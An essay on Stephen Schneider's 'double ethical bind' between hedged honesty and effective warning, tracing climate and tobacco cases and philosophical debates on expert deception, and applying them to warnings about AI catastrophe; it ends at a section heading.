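# The scientist's double ethical bind: hedged honesty and effective warning, from climate change to AI risk

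## The dilemma Stephen Schneider described

The American climate scientist Stephen Schneider used the term "double ethical bind" for a conflict between two duties. A scientist owes the public an accurate account of a finding, including its doubts. A scientist who thinks the finding points to serious harm also has reason to make people listen, and people seldom listen to a statement made up mostly of doubts. Schneider described the problem in 1988 while writing about global warming, but anyone who has to warn of a danger before the evidence is complete faces the same problem.

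Schneider (1945–2010) learned early in his career the risks of publishing a bold finding. In 1971 he and Ichtiaque Rasool published a modelling study of industrial aerosols, fine particles in the air that cool the Earth. *My 2009 ‘Climate Book of the Year’* (Hulme, 2026) describes how they found that by 2100 this cooling could outweigh the warming from carbon dioxide by a factor of four, and how a public controversy about a coming ice age followed. Within a few years, better data and models had reversed the conclusion. Schneider published the errors in his own hypothesis and called this "a very proud event", according to *Stephen Schneider* (Santer and Ehrlich, 2014), a memoir by two colleagues. He later founded the journal *Climatic Change* and wrote for each of the first five reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.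 He also often appeared on television, which irritated older climatologists who wanted more caution with tentative results.

### The summer of 1988

Heat, drought and fires struck the United States in the summer of 1988. By July the news weeklies were running cover stories that tied the weather to the greenhouse effect, the warming that carbon dioxide and other gases cause by trapping heat. Schneider (1988) discussed this coverage in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, an editorial for *Climatic Change*. He had argued for years that emissions could change the climate on an unprecedented scale, and he was pleased that the idea had finally reached the public, but the way it had been reported bothered him. Television showed ruined crops and dried-up rivers, and covered the physics in a ten-second graphic of yellow arrows coming down and fewer red arrows going back up. Most reports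 did not try to separate what researchers accepted from what they considered speculative. He wrote that the link between one hot summer and a global trend was gaining credibility "simply from its repeated assertion".

The evidence for that link was thin. The more immediate cause of the drought in May and June was a jet stream out of its usual position, which sent storms into Canada. Schneider's colleague Kevin Trenberth suspected that unusually cold water in the equatorial Pacific had shifted it. Schneider therefore worried that if the next summer turned out cold and wet, which was quite possible, scientists could lose the public's interest and some of their own credibility. This complicates the dilemma, because honesty helps a warning stay effective, while a claim that goes beyond the evidence may win attention one year and lose it the next.

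The editorial describes a bind with two sides. Loyalty to the scientific method means testing and retesting ideas, and in public it leads to comments full of caveats. The wish to make the world a better place means promoting one's own view of what should happen, which Schneider said scientists must do only after openly admitting their values. The two sides conflict on national television, where a twenty-second spot could reach 50 million Americans but left no time for hedging, that is, for adding words or numbers that show how uncertain a claim is. Schneider offered no formula for resolving the conflict. He thought that, like other ethical questions, it involved "uneasy trade-offs among worthy but conflicting values".

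Schneider did rule out silence. He warned that scientists who avoid public speaking because they find it uncomfortable leave others to describe the science, and are partly to blame if they dislike the descriptions.

### The loaded dice

Schneider tried to be both honest and effective by comparing a region's summer to a throw of a gigantic set of dice, with perhaps 120 faces instead of the twelve on an ordinary pair. Some faces stand for warm months and others for cold, wet or dry ones. A long record of past weather gives the odds of each. Those odds hold for the future only if the causes of the weather stay the same, and greenhouse gases are changing them. In this comparison, the gases replace some cold faces with warm ones and, if certain models are right about the interiors of continents, some wet faces with dry ones.

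In a made-up example, 40 of the 120 faces mean a hot summer, so one comes every three years on average. Warming then turns another 20 faces hot, which raises the chance to one in two. A single hot summer is only one and a half times as likely with the loaded dice as with the fair ones, so it is slight evidence of loading. Ten summers are not much better evidence, because fair dice would give five or more hot ones about one time in five. The difference becomes plain only over something like fifty summers, since fair dice would produce 25 or more hot ones about once in a hundred tries.

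Schneider drew two lessons from the image. The first was that nobody could tell whether the summer of 1988 was an extreme fluctuation or a sign of loaded dice. The second was that waiting for enough throws to be sure is risky, because people would then have to adapt to a much larger change than if they had begun to cut emissions early. He added that whether the evidence is already strong enough to justify action is a value judgement, whichever way one answers.

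The dice image works rather well in public speech. It fits into a short interview and draws on something everyone understands. It also conveys the uncertainty along with the warning, because a listener who understands why the dice are dangerous also understands why one hot summer proves nothing. If the summer of 1989 had been cold, a scientist who had used the image would have had nothing to retract.

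### The interview and the invented sentence

The bind is best known from an interview that Schneider gave to Jonathan Schell for *Discover* magazine in October 1989. Schneider (1996) later reprinted the passage in full. He told Schell that scientists in effect promise the whole truth, including "the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But they are also human beings who would like to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, and for that they need broad public support, which requires media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he continued, along with simplified and dramatic statements, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have." He said that no formula could solve the problem and that each scientist had to decide on the right balance "between being effective and being honest". He ended by saying, "I hope that means being both."

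The interview follows the editorial's reasoning but words it more loosely. In 1988 Schneider had observed of the media that promoting concern "usually means offering few caveats". In the interview this became "we have to". The interview passage also omitted the editorial's duty to declare one's values and its dice metaphor, leaving a statement that was very easy to cut.

The most damaging cut version of Schneider's statement came from Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland who held that almost every measure of human welfare was improving. In *Resources and Population* (1996), an article for the American Physical Society's newspaper, Simon said that he did not criticise people whose warnings turned out wrong unless they were wilfully ignorant or dishonest. But he said some forecasters knowingly exaggerated, and gave Schneider as his example. He quoted Schneider as saying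 that scientists "should consider stretching the truth" to win support. Schneider never said this. The quotation ran these invented words into his real ones and stopped just before he said he hoped scientists would be both honest and effective.

APS News (1996) ran a front-page correction in its August/September issue, explaining that Simon's notice of the error had arrived after the March issue was in print. It also gave Schneider space to respond. He replied that the invented sentence was not the only problem, because the genuine extract was also misleading without its context. He had told Simon this in November 1995, during a debate for Australian television, and Simon had used the extract again months later. Schneider wrote that in the interview he had been expressing disdain for a soundbite culture that forces the bind on everyone who enters the popular media. He rejected the idea that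 the end justifies the means and said that he had campaigned against it.

The correction did little to stop the misquotation from spreading. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005) in *Google and the quote doctors*, found a shortened version in the *Times Higher Education Supplement* and traced its omissions to a *Guardian* article from earlier that year. He guessed that it had come there from Bjørn Lomborg, a critic of environmentalist claims, by way of *The Economist*, though Lomborg had printed the full text in a footnote. The blog ClimateSight reproduces a version from the *Detroit News* in which "To do that" directly follows the remark that scientists are human beings. "That" originally referred to reducing a risk, but in this version it refers to nothing. DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate misinformation, found the invented words in a 2014 legal filing that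 cited Schneider's own correction as their source.

Quiggin found it ironic that people who believed Schneider to be a dangerous scaremonger had simplified and dramatised their evidence in a good cause, just as they accused him of doing. But the omission was not always hostile. Hulme, a climate researcher, left out the quotation's last sentence in his book *Why We Disagree About Climate Change* and had to issue a correction.

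### Why the full quotation still troubles people

Restoring the missing sentence does not satisfy everyone. In *We Shouldn't Have to Choose Between Effectiveness & Honesty*, a letter sent to the newspaper from Germany later in 1996, Paul Roman granted that Simon had misquoted Schneider but thought the false version had captured Schneider's thinking, apart from "a crude overstatement". He believed that scientists must not weigh honesty against anything else, and he had seen enough of self-appointed saviours with flexible ethics in twentieth-century Europe.

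A forensic scientist made a similar case in the comments under John Q's post. When he testifies in court, he wrote, he has to bring out the limits of his results himself instead of waiting for cross-examination to expose them. He thought that *hoping* to be honest was too weak, and that a scientist who cannot talk to a reporter without misleading people should not talk to reporters. An astronomer who models the Sun disagreed. His papers on a disputed measurement of the Sun's composition carried all the usual qualifications, but he would feel justified in telling a journalist that the new figures were simply wrong, because that was what he had concluded. A science journalist added that people who have heard nothing about a problem tend to assume that all is well, so a warning that fails to register leaves them with a false belief rather than no belief.

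The climate scientist Judith Curry (2011) argues in *Stephen Schneider and the ‘Double Ethical Bind’ of Climate Change* that the bind arises only for scientists who try to influence the public and policy, not for a researcher who discusses a new result with a reporter. She is right that the wish to persuade adds much of the pressure. But the twenty-second limit applies to everybody, so even a researcher with no policy aims has to decide which caveats to include.

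The critics have a point about Schneider's wording. Balancing honesty against effect suggests that a speaker may give up some of one for the other. Hostile editing didn't create that impression, since the 1988 editorial also treats the two as values to trade off. But the charge that he endorsed lying is unfounded. Schneider never recommended saying anything untrue, and the one worked example he gave in 1988 was an image designed to convey the uncertainty. He described a real pressure and expressed a hope, while his critics wanted a rule. He also left it unclear how much "little mention" allows.

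Part of that unclarity comes from conflating three things a speaker can do: say something false, leave out doubts, or choose what to stress. It would have been false to tell viewers in 1988 that research had proved greenhouse gases caused the drought. Saying that emissions will make such summers more common, without mentioning that the forecast rests on imperfect models, leaves out doubts. Mentioning both the jet stream and the rising odds, but leading with the odds, is a choice of emphasis. With his invented sentence, Simon accused Schneider of favouring falsehood. Schneider's actual words concern leaving out doubts, and the dice are an example of emphasis.

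The dispute is about omission, because falsehood is easy to condemn and emphasis is unavoidable. Whether leaving out a caveat deceives listeners depends on what they come to believe. The astronomer's blunt answer leaves a newspaper reader about as confident as the astronomer is, but the television reports of 1988 left many viewers surer of the link between drought and warming than any careful climatologist was.

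### Schneider's remedies and the kinds of uncertainty

In his 1996 reply, Schneider named two ways out of the bind, both of which his critics had ignored. Scientists can use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and they can back every short statement with longer work, from editorials to articles to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. He also urged scientists to say which of their probabilities are objective and which are subjective, and to separate the scientific questions of "what can happen" and "what are the odds" from "what to do", which is a choice about values.

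An objective probability comes from counting, as when doctors give a drug to half the patients in a trial and compare the outcomes. A subjective probability is an expert's judgement about a system too complex or too unusual for that method. Most statements about the future climate are subjective. Schneider told Antonucci (2010), in *Facing the Heat*, that the way to get objective data on the warming of 2050 is to "wait till 2050 and measure it". The dice image needs to be labelled subjective as much as any forecast does, because a listener may assume that climate scientists found their odds by counting, as a gambler can by counting the faces on a die.

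In the same interview Schneider described the odds as a bell curve, with roughly a 10 percent chance that warming would not amount to much, roughly a 10 percent chance that it would be terrible, and everything else in between. He compared deciding how much to spend on avoiding the bad end to deciding how much insurance to buy, and said that expertise in physics gave nobody a special right to make that decision. He also kept the science separate from his own values in front of hostile audiences. Curry reproduces an exchange from Australian television shortly before Schneider's death. A man in the audience complained that he never heard climate scientists admit doubt, and Schneider answered that leaving out the better cases would be as irresponsible as leaving out the worst. He then said that he personally would not run a 10 percent risk with the planet's life support, and made clear that this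 was his own value judgement.

These habits help, but few of 50 million viewers will look for the book behind a soundbite. Labels also get cut in editing, as the last sentence of the *Discover* passage was. Schneider complained in the same exchange that the media sorted scientists into "end of the world" and "good for you", the two least likely outcomes. He had more success inside the profession. He and Richard Moss wrote guidance that gave IPCC authors a common way to state confidence in their findings, and colleagues nicknamed the pair the "uncertainty cops", Santer and Ehrlich report.

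Speakers can present uncertainty in several forms. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge. In 1988, for example, nobody knew for certain why the jet stream had moved. Consensus uncertainty is presented as disagreement among experts or sources, as when a programme seats a worried scientist opposite an unworried one. Technical uncertainty is given as a number, such as a margin of error, a range, or Schneider's 10 percent at each end of the curve. A speaker can often present the same state of knowledge in any of these forms. For example, a speaker can describe the response of clouds to warming as something scientists do not yet understand, a dispute between research groups, or a range of temperatures. None of these forms implies that the danger is small. Schneider wrote in the first issue of his journal in 1977 that "the sword of uncertainty cuts in two directions", meaning that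 things may turn out better or worse than the best estimate.

### Warning of AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. AI risk communicators are the people who warn of it, whether researchers, campaigners, officials or executives. They face a choice much like Schneider's, because they too have a few seconds of airtime for a complicated argument. In one respect they must hedge more than he did to be honest. Climatologists had a century of temperature records, but there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds, so any probability they offer is largely subjective. The temptation to drop the hedges is also stronger, because people cannot learn from an extinction and do better the next time. But as with the cold, wet summer, if they sound certain that disaster is close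 and some years pass without one, the public may stop listening, even if the danger has grown.

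## Philosophical arguments on honesty and effect in expert warnings

Schneider treated honesty as one of several values to balance, and he never settled how many doubts a scientist may leave out. Philosophers have since argued over both points. Some say honesty should never be traded off against other values. Others think that when the public misunderstands how science works, a candid expert can leave people with less accurate beliefs than a less candid one would.

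Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer take the strict position in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (2014). They had in mind the IPCC's fourth assessment, whose incomplete sea-level figures could lead readers to underestimate the danger, and they wanted scientists to settle such cases by principle instead of improvising. They name five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, transparency about process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. They call honesty "intrinsic to science", so scientists may not trade any of it for something else. Other principles matter only as means, and scientists may trade them against each other. For instance, a coastal planner may find a rough worst-case figure more useful than a precise figure that omits the worst case.

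One possible argument for honesty is that science works only if scientists report what they think the evidence shows. Scientists who address the public as scientists rely on the authority of science, so they must also meet its standard of honesty. This argument rules out falsehood, but it does not settle how many caveats an honest scientist should include.

In *The ethics of expert communication* (2023), Desmond criticizes codes of conduct for using "honesty" and "transparency" interchangeably. Nobody can be fully transparent, since that would mean reading out every relevant article. Advice has to be selective for people to act on it, which is why weather forecasters leave out their equations. His main example is the climate scientist James Hansen, who told the US Congress in 1988 that he was 99 percent sure greenhouse gases were causing a lasting rise in temperature. Other climatologists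 objected that the models of the time did not support that number. Hansen replied that he was describing the science accurately. Carbon dioxide had risen from 280 to 350 parts per million since the nineteenth century, and he found it inconceivable that this had no effect.

Desmond thinks Hansen was honest in an important sense, but that depends on how listeners understood the 99 percent figure. It was sincere as a statement of Hansen's own judgement but misleading as a summary of what his field had established, and a senator could not easily tell which one he was hearing.

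Desmond's own test is whether an expert's selection of facts helps listeners pursue their goals, which he calls persuasion, or is meant to control their decision, which he calls manipulation. Suppose a physicist detects a radiation leak at a power plant but cannot measure its strength, and tells the neighbours that it is "highly dangerous". Desmond does not consider this manipulative, because the neighbours care about their health and can now protect it. He admits that the line is hard to draw and leaves it to the expert's practical wisdom.

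### When candour misleads

Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), denies that scientists have any basic duty to be honest, sincere, open or transparent. On his account, people who learn from experts whose work they cannot check rely on two premises. The sociological premise is that scientific institutions work well enough that the best explanation for scientists making a claim is that it meets scientific standards of evidence. The epistemological premise is that if a claim meets those standards, the listener should accept it too. Someone may grant that astrologers follow the rules of astrology and still see no reason to believe them, because the epistemological premise fails for astrology. Climate sceptics usually respect scientific standards but doubt that climate scientists follow them, so they reject the sociological premise.

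John says that many people judge whether science is working by a false picture of it. They may think that a good scientist drops a theory at the first contrary result, although new theories often need stubborn defenders until the evidence comes in. His central case is the 2009 "climategate" affair, in which private emails between climate scientists became public. One message mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, notes that, on closer inspection, the emails showed nothing like fraud, but outsiders were comparing them with an idealised image of how scientists talk.

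John then argues that the purpose of speaking to the public is to get people to believe well-founded claims. People with a false picture of science may reject such a claim if they hear about its uncertainties, but accept it otherwise. He concludes that honesty is a sensible default but not a basic duty. If the public takes a range of forecasts as a sign of incompetence, a falsely precise figure may lead people to the true belief that the climate is changing dangerously. John calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. He compares it to a shepherd who sees one wolf and shouts that a pack is attacking. The villagers come to believe, correctly, that the sheep are in danger.

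John limits this permission by also forbidding "wishful speaking", which means putting forward poorly established claims to serve some goal other than knowledge. The shepherd may call one wolf a pack, but he may not raise the alarm on a hunch. John therefore does not permit a researcher who considers an AI catastrophe possible to announce that it is coming.

The wolf example is also unusually favourable to him, since the villagers only have to decide whether to run up the hill. Most people who act on a warning also need to know how large the danger is. A town deciding how high to build its sea wall needs to know that the water may rise above the forecast level, and a spuriously exact forecast leaves that out.

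Moore sees a different difficulty with well-leading, which works only if the audience does not know about it and already trusts the speaker. In the climategate affair, many people began from suspicion. He accepts that the practice is common. The economist Dani Rodrik has described colleagues who argue about the drawbacks of trade agreements in seminars but keep the caveats out of public debate to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians". But Moore doubts that experts must either deceive people or confuse them. Few citizens assess scientists directly. Most rely on what he calls trust proxies, such as journalists, members of parliament or campaign groups, who take the time to look closely. AIDS activists did this for many patients, and by challenging the design of clinical trials they may have improved the science as well. On this view, experts can be candid with people who know enough to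 interpret what they hear.

The statistician Keith O'Rourke, in *To better enable others to avoid being misled when trying to learn* (2018), thinks John's model suits settled findings that scientists want to pass on. He thinks it suits open-ended research poorly, because people then have to follow the reasoning, not merely learn that experts agree. He adds that statisticians choose their methods in largely idiosyncratic ways, so even the sociological premise is doubtful for them. The risk of AI catastrophe is much closer to open-ended research than to a settled finding. Researchers disagree about it, so a listener who wants to defer to the experts still has to decide which ones.

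### Competition for trust and the duties it brings

John assumes that people in modern societies let science govern their beliefs. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, thinks this assumption needs to be stated as a third premise, since many people no longer make it. Figdor, a philosopher and former news journalist, points out that scientific bodies compete for belief with broadcasters, companies and social media. Her "priority premise" is that people should rank scientific institutions and their standards above these rivals. A person can agree that the IPCC keeps to good standards and still follow a rival they rank higher.

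This gives her another explanation for fragile trust. John had remarked that showing people the inside of a sausage factory does not necessarily sell sausages. Figdor answers that people will eat the sausages anyway if the alternative is hunger. Science used to have few competitors, but now it has many and must earn back its standing. She thinks openness helps because it treats the public with respect. Journalists, who never enjoyed the deference that scientists did, have already become more open. *The New York Times* explains why it withholds a source's name and how it verifies reports from a war. The newspaper evidently expects openness to help, but these examples do not show that readers trust it more as a result, and Figdor concedes that transparency may not lead to acceptance.

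Her objection to dishonest speech does not depend on how readers react. John condemns wishful speaking because it treats people's beliefs as mere means. Figdor says the shepherd does the same, since his final aim is to save the sheep. John could reply that the villagers at least learn something true. The result does differ in that way, but the shepherd has still decided what the villagers ought to believe without their agreement.

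Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, argues that expert authorities have strong obligations to be open, honest and transparent because they occupy positions of public trust. Barimah (2024), in *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts*, develops a similar argument in more detail. Laypeople cannot check what an expert tells them, so they are open to betrayal. An expert who advises the public invites them to rely on the advice and vouches for its truth, and so takes on a moral obligation to honour their trust. This explains why people who discover that an expert deceived them feel wronged, even if the deception did them no harm. A scientist who never addresses the public has not taken on this particular obligation.

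Barimah's account applies easily to AI risk communicators, because the obligation comes from asking people to believe you, whether or not you are a professor. A campaigner or an executive who warns of extinction on television therefore has the same obligation.

A defender of well-leading might answer that honouring people's trust sometimes means protecting them from the facts. Doctors used to think so. Moore recalls a 1961 survey in which 90 percent of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer, partly because they feared suicides, though they had no good evidence for that fear. The doctors were probably worse at judging how patients would react than at judging cancer, and there is little reason to think climate or AI researchers are better at predicting how the public will react.

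### Falsehoods that teach

Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, builds on John's suggestion and tries to say exactly when a scientist may deceive people. He considers scientists who could easily give a more accurate account but knowingly give a less accurate one and conceal the fact, leaving aside honest mistakes and unavoidable approximations. On his account, an educational falsehood must leave its audience better informed overall. He therefore does not defend Anthony Fauci, the American health official who played down the value of masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, partly to save supplies for health workers, because this left people who wanted to protect themselves knowing less about how to do it.

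Lepoutre describes three ways this can happen. Simplification removes detail that would hide the main point. A map that gives the whole Earth a single colour for its average temperature is wrong about every region that has cooled, but it makes the overall warming easy to see. Exaggeration enlarges something that people would otherwise miss. Suppose most members of a panel expect about the same rise in sea level and a few expect much more or much less. If the dissenters keep quiet and the panel publishes one figure, the panel overstates how much its members agree. But the public tends to underestimate how much climate scientists agree, so the overstatement may bring people closer to the truth about the strength of the evidence. Familiarity makes a subject easier to grasp by turning it into a story or comparing it to a known object, such as a greenhouse.

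The ozone "hole" involved all three. In 1985 scientists reported an especially thin area in the ozone layer above the Antarctic. The ozone there had decreased but not vanished, and a referee objected to "hole" in the title of one scientific article, so the word was changed to "decrease". "Hole" caught on anyway. A well-known NASA satellite image used single colours for wide ranges of measurements, which made the thin area look like a gap with a clear edge. Most people found thinning layers in the stratosphere hard to picture, but they knew about holes in shields from *Star Trek*. The image of a hole helped them understand a real danger, and governments soon agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible.

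This is better evidence for metaphor than for deception. Lepoutre grants that scientists who say "hole" as an obvious figure of speech deceive nobody. For a case of deception, he has to imagine scientists who want the public to believe in a literal hole because people would otherwise miss the urgency. The history does not show that people had to believe in a literal hole to see the urgency. Schneider's dice were also a metaphor, and they worked without hiding anything.

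Lepoutre mainly addresses the objection that deception is wrong even when people learn from it. He concedes that deception bypasses people's reasoning, which takes away some of their autonomy. But he argues that it can also add to their autonomy, because people who know that climate change is real can better pursue their own aims, whether they care most about forests or about industry.

Lepoutre is less convincing on trust. He admits that the hostile media that make a falsehood seem necessary are also likely to expose it. He answers that candour can damage trust too, and that trust in climate science has stayed fairly high even though scientists already mask disagreement. But much of the public may never have noticed the masking, so their continued trust is weak evidence of how they would react if they discovered it. Lepoutre himself treats this evidence as tentative.

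Lepoutre ends by setting three conditions that a falsehood must meet. First, it must do more good than harm to people's understanding. Second, there must be no honest way to achieve the same thing, which is more likely when the subject is complex and urgent, the public knows little about it, and influential voices are spreading confusion. Third, someone else must be able to check on the speaker. For this, Lepoutre suggests panels with diverse members, or a committee of trained citizens or advisers who can question the scientists and blow the whistle.

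A warning of AI catastrophe resembles Lepoutre's examples in some ways. The subject is complex, most people know little about it, and companies with large sums at stake take part in the debate. But Lepoutre's examples all start from a truth that scientists have already established. Dissenters on a climate panel can let the majority's figure stand because they accept that it meets a high standard of evidence, even if they would have chosen another. Researchers who disagree about AI catastrophe have no such figure, and they also disagree about how urgent the danger is. If half of them think that the danger is remote, a speaker who exaggerates it cannot know whether the audience is moving towards the truth or away from it.

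The disagreement does not undermine a more modest claim, such as that some leading researchers think AI could cause human extinction and others do not, but this claim is true and easy to understand, so nobody needs a falsehood to convey it. The requirement of outside checks is also hard to meet, because no panel checks what a campaigner or executive says when speaking alone. Speakers can still use simplifications and metaphors. They may say that a future system might "want" to avoid being switched off, provided the audience can tell that this is shorthand for how the system would behave.

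### Bad news and trust

The philosopher of science Byron Hyde agrees with John that candour can do harm, but he draws a different conclusion. His *Lying increases trust in science* (2025) begins with what he calls the transparency paradox: trust in science requires transparency, yet transparency can reduce trust. Hyde argues that the effect depends on what institutions disclose. Good news raises trust, while bad news, such as a conflict of interest or a failed experiment, lowers it. An institution that cared only about trust would therefore always report good news, and might have to lie to do so.

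Hyde finds this troubling and does not recommend it. He argues that bad news does so much damage because people imagine that science is infallible, and that the remedy is to teach them how it really works. In a shorter essay, *There is a cost to being honest about science* (2025), he writes that openness might build trust if people saw scientists as fallible human beings who can still do good work.

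Hyde's argument shows why the amount of trust is a poor measure of success. An institution that hides a conflict of interest may gain trust without deserving it. John doubted that education could help with an urgent problem because it is slow. Hyde's remedy is slow too, but silence does harm in the meantime. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) describes how people lose confidence when official guidance changes without explanation, because they were not shown the reasoning.

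A hedge also probably does not count as bad news in Hyde's sense, because a margin of error is not a sign of misconduct or failure. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), experiments suggest that giving a numerical range does not generally undermine trust. A researcher who warns about AI while working for a company that sells it has a conflict of interest to disclose, and audiences may mind that more than a wide range of probabilities.

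### How much evidence is enough

Both John and Lepoutre assume that experts can tell which claims are well founded. But evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so whoever accepts or rejects one risks being wrong. Philosophers call this inductive risk. In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists therefore have to make value judgements. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

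In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) applies this reasoning to AI catastrophe. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Many people whom emergency rooms treat as possible heart attack patients turn out to be fine, but sending a real one home would be far worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price's rule is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. AI might threaten eight billion people instead of a crew of seven, so Price suggests that the acceptable risk should be no higher than in commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. He acknowledges that the AI debate has major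 figures on both sides, but puts the heavier burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the danger.

Price has shown that a small chance of extinction deserves attention, but not that extinction is likely. A speaker who cites the argument as evidence that it is likely claims too much. The rule also needs a way to select which risks deserve attention, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe. Price's way is to listen to people with relevant expertise, which again raises the question of what to do when they disagree.

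Another American philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they should report how probable a hypothesis is and let the people who must act weigh the consequences. He pointed out that one finding may inform many decisions. It matters more that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus if doctors will give it to children than if vets will give it to animals, so no single standard of proof suits both uses.

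Jeffrey's reply is the philosophical case for hedged honesty. Someone who says flatly that a chemical is safe, or that AI will kill everyone, has decided which mistakes matter most and has hidden that decision from the audience. Someone who gives a probability leaves the decision to the listener. Sarikaya (2022) gives the example of a scientist who is 70 percent confident that a pollutant is toxic. On a view like Jeffrey's, the scientist should say that it is likely to be toxic, not that it is. Schneider did much the same when he kept his 10 percent estimate separate from his own unwillingness to run the risk.

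There is also a practical argument for this. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that officials who do not know how firm their science is may find their opponents attacking weaknesses nobody had told them about. It also concedes that experts can sound so hesitant that other people's overstated claims push theirs aside.

Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. A scientist who reports a probability of 10 percent has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 10 percent and not 2 or 30. To arrive at the number, the scientist had to choose which data to trust, which models to include and when to stop checking. Any of these choices could be wrong, and how harmful a mistake would be may bear on each of them. Adding that one is 80 percent sure of the 10 percent does not help,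 because the same question arises about the 80.

The rejoinder is strongest where probabilities are subjective, as they are for AI catastrophe. Two researchers who have read the same papers might say 2 percent and 20 percent because they differ over which scenarios to take seriously. But this doesn't support flat assertion, which requires the same choices plus a judgment that the evidence is strong enough to drop the hedge. A speaker can also make fewer disputable choices by giving a wide range, or by saying only that nobody can rule out the outcome. Jeffrey was wrong if he thought hedging could remove the speaker's values from a report, but hedging does reduce their influence.

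Scientists can be open about the values that remain, as Schneider urged, but people who think that proper science involves no values may take this as an admission of bias, and people with other values may discount the finding. A full list of every judgement would also overwhelm any audience. Hiding the values, however, reinforces the false belief that science has none, which is what makes openness risky, and anyone who later discovers them will suspect a hidden agenda. A sensible compromise is to declare the judgements that could change what a listener decides. A toxicologist can say whether a safety limit gives more weight to the danger of missing a poison or to the harm done by banning a safe substance. An AI risk communicator can say, "I would accept long delays in useful technology to avoid a small chance of extinction," and listeners who would not accept those delays can adjust.

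### Doubt as a reason to act

Rudner's argument gives reason to question the framing of the problem as honesty against effectiveness, which assumes that every admitted doubt weakens the warning. Precautionary policy rests on the opposite idea, that when a harm could be grave and irreversible, uncertainty about it is no reason to wait and may be a reason to act sooner. Scientists who regard caveats as a sacrifice they make for honesty have already partly conceded that doubt counts against action, a concession that opponents of regulation welcome. They have also treated the public question of how much evidence a society should demand before it protects itself as a matter of the speaker's own conscience.

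Schneider himself treated uncertainty as a reason to act early, both in his image of loaded dice and in his comparison with insurance. But when he described the double ethical bind to *Discover*, he presented doubts only as an obstacle to being heard.

In Desmond's power plant example, the physicist could say, "We can't measure the leak yet, so please leave now." This warning is short and completely honest, and the doubt is the reason for leaving. The framing leaves out this option when it limits the choice to an alarming overstatement or a discouraging caveat.

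Rebuilding an energy system or halting a technology requires a much larger sacrifice than leaving home for a night, and uncertainty alone doesn't determine how much people should give up. Two people may agree that uncertainty about AI catastrophe justifies precaution, while one wants companies to test their systems before release and the other wants them to stop building.

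## Documents and case studies: how companies used scientific doubt and how scientists responded

If a society waits for certainty before it acts, anyone who profits from delay has an interest in keeping it uncertain. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies understood this. Lawsuits, leaks and a publicist's archive have since exposed company papers that describe manufactured doubt, an organised effort to make a finding look less certain than it is in order to delay action. The papers matter to Schneider's dilemma because they show how companies can use an honest scientist's caveats.

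### A meeting at the Plaza Hotel

Americans smoked about 49 cigarettes per person in 1900 and more than 3,000 by 1950. Lung cancer, almost unknown at the start of the century, had by then become a leading cause of cancer deaths among men. In *Written Direct*, his 2004 testimony for the US government's case against the cigarette makers, the medical historian Allan Brandt describes how researchers worked out the cause. Some attributed the rise to car exhaust, asphalt roads or better diagnosis. In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, compared hundreds of lung cancer patients with control groups, and both teams linked the disease to smoking. In December 1953 Wynder reported producing cancers in mice by painting their backs with tar from cigarette smoke.

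That same month Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, called the heads of the major companies to the Plaza Hotel in New York. They had stopped meeting in 1939 after a conviction for price fixing. Brandt dates the first session to 14 December, while PBS's *A Council of War* gives the 15th. Only Liggett & Myers stayed out, because it thought it best to ignore the controversy. The others hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. According to the firm's minutes, quoted in SourceWatch's *Tobacco industry public relations strategies*, the executives wanted a long-term, "entirely 'pro-cigarette'" campaign.

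The executives had in mind a committee for "public information", but John Hill, who ran the firm, doubted that smokers would believe companies that simply called the harm unproven. He suggested that the companies sponsor research and put the word "research" in the committee's name. On 28 December the executives approved the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, and in January 1954 it introduced itself in 448 newspapers with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which Hill's staff had written. In it, the companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health and pledged money for research.

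In an early assessment for these clients, Hill and Knowlton wrote that the only problem was confidence, and how to establish it "in a perhaps long interim when scientific doubts must remain". The firm was counting on the uncertainty to last. Some of the companies' own scientists had fewer doubts. In February 1953 Claude Teague of R.J. Reynolds had reviewed the published studies and concluded that they tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. By 1959 his colleague Alan Rodgman had identified about thirty related hydrocarbons in cigarette smoke, eight of which caused skin cancer in mice. The committee's scientific director, the biologist C. C. Little, maintained publicly that tobacco tar contained no known carcinogens.

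### "Doubt is our product"

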